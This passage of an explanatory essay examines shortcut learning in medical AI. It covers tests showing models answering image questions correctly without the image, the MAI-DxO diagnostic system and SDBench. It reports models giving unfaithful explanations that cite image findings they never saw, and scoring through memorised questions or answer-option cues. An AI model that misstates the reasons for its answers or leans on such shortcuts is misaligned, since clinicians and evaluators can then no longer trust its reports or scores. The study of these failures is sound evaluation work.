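The survey of shortcuts also describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioners' faces. He could not answer without seeing a face. Researchers now test language models in the same way, by removing a cue and checking whether the answers change.

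Gu, Fu and colleagues did this in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), a Microsoft Research study, using multiple-choice questions that pair a short patient description with a medical image. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-VL2. One set of questions came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The last column below covers 175 of these that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Guessing would get 20% right.

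| Model | All questions, with images | All questions, without images | Questions that need the image, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 37.7% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 37.1% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 3.4% |

High scores in the middle column are not necessarily a fault, because a good doctor could also answer some of these questions from the description. The last column is more troubling, because GPT-5 answered 66 of the 175 questions correctly without the image, when guessing would have got about 35 right. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen some of the questions during training, since many are public, or may have learned which diagnoses tend to be correct.

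They then replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. This should make the questions easier, and GPT-5's score did rise from 66.3% to 90.9% when it had the image. Without the image, its score fell to exactly 20%. Some of these questions offered little text beyond "What is the diagnosis?", so the list of options was the main clue left. With the original options, the model had either recognised the list or used the wrong options to work out which answer was likely to be right.

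Other results are less clear. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, GPT-5 got ten fewer questions right without images and eight more right with them. Gu and colleagues think the gain of eight may be chance. Some of the loss of ten may be chance too, although shuffling lowered accuracy without images for every model they tried it on.

In the test closest to a real diagnosis, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to associate certain images with certain answers and weren't really combining the image with the text. That seems too strong, because GPT-5 would have scored at most 17% if it had kept all its old answers, so it must often have changed its answer to fit the new image. The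 researchers also acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

Gu and colleagues found that accuracy improved modestly from one generation of models to the next, even after they had removed shortcuts. GPT-5, released a few months after o3, had almost the same scores. GPT-4o, the oldest of OpenAI's four models, scored lowest without images because it often refused to answer, as a patient would want a doctor to do without seeing the scan. The newer models guessed, but this was arguably what the researchers had asked for, since their instructions told every model to reply only with one of the options. All these models are now more than a year old, and their scores can't be assumed to apply to their successors.

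### Stated reasons

Language models can also explain their answers, but an explanation reveals which cues a model used only if it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually led to the answer. Whether an explanation is faithful is a separate question from whether it is medically correct.

A model's explanation is unusually easy to test when the image is missing. If the model answers correctly without an image and then justifies the answer by what the image shows, the explanation can't be true. Gu and colleagues found such cases in models' explanations. They also found models that reasoned step by step from features they had misread or invented, and others that applied a plausible rule of thumb to a patient it didn't fit. In some examples, the researchers asked GPT-5 for its reasons only after it had answered. Those explanations resemble the reasons Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave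 for choosing a pair of stockings.

These examples prove that a confident explanation can be false, but they don't show how often that happens when the model has all the information. To measure it, researchers could take a large set of questions and give half of them an irrelevant hint, such as a note that a colleague favours one option. Where the hint changes the answer, a faithful explanation has to mention the hint. This test doesn't require any understanding of how the model works inside.

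### People and models under the same tests

Changing a cue is much easier with a model than with a person. Gu and colleagues could give a model the same 175 questions repeatedly with different options, and a model that starts afresh each time doesn't remember the earlier versions. A doctor would recognise the case and probably guess the purpose of the study. But companies replace their models every few months, and researchers then have to start the tests again.

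People and models both do badly when a change of setting goes undetected. Investigators who had learned from brief training fires misread rooms that had burned for longer. Similarly, the pneumonia network had learned to recognise images from Mount Sinai, which did not help it in Indiana. A person may at least notice that a place is unfamiliar and ask for help, but the network gave every image a score, even those from an unfamiliar hospital.

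Caruana's model is far easier to inspect than any human expert because its graphs show its entire rule, whereas a formula fitted to a doctor's decisions only approximates the doctor's rule. Large neural networks are closer to people in this respect, since researchers have to infer the networks' cues from their behaviour.

The doctors in the pneumonia project could see why the asthma rule was dangerous because they knew how hospitals treat asthma, which was not in the data. The models of the 1990s had only the patients' records. Current language models have also learned from medical textbooks and articles, so they could probably have questioned the rule too.

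But a causal theory helps only if it is true. The fire investigators' theory about accelerants and the clinicians' theory about watchful eyes just made bad cues more convincing. The doctors in the pneumonia project had better grounds for theirs, because asthma's danger to the lungs doesn't depend on anyone's impression of past cases.

### Microsoft's simulated cases

On average, AI now does better than doctors in at least some tests of diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* presented a study, published in *Science*, of a system called MAI-DxO. An earlier version of the *Science* paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describes how the system uses a language model to simulate a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses and choose what to ask next.

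*SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, uses 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system under test starts with only a short summary that doesn't give away the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests one at a time. A second program, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only on request. When the system commits to a diagnosis, a third program compares it with the true one and rates it from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as correct.

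According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of these cases. Physicians found it in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they couldn't. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%, so the gap is not confined to rare diseases. Microsoft compared the system with physicians working alone, not with teams of specialists, so the gap, though very large, might be smaller in a hospital where doctors can consult one another.

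The score measures how often the final diagnosis was right, so we can infer little from it about the cues behind the diagnosis. Two systems could each solve 83% of the journal's cases, one by recognising the diseases and the other partly by having learned that the journal tends to publish rare ones. The second would do worse in an ordinary clinic, where it would favour rare diagnoses for people with common diseases. MAI-DxO's score on the emergency cases makes it unlikely that the journal's preference for rare diseases explains most of its success, but those cases could contain regularities of their own. A physician's lower score doesn't show that she used spurious cues either, since she may never have seen the disease.

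The design does rule out some shortcuts. If a system orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result. Otherwise, a missing result would reveal that the patient's own doctors had not thought the test worth doing, which is the kind of clue the pneumonia model picked up from unrecorded blood tests. The benchmark also records everything the system asks for. This helps narrow down the cues the system could have used, since it can't have relied on a scan it never ordered, but it doesn't show how much weight each cue had.

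To learn how much weight the system gives each finding, researchers could change one finding in a case, rerun the simulation and see whether the diagnosis changes only when it should. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue that tests of medical AI should assess its reasoning and the safety of its process as well as its final answers. Microsoft's next step is a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who independently evaluate the same patients. The study will show whether MAI-DxO stays accurate in a new setting, since the pneumonia network's score fell when it was tested in Indiana.
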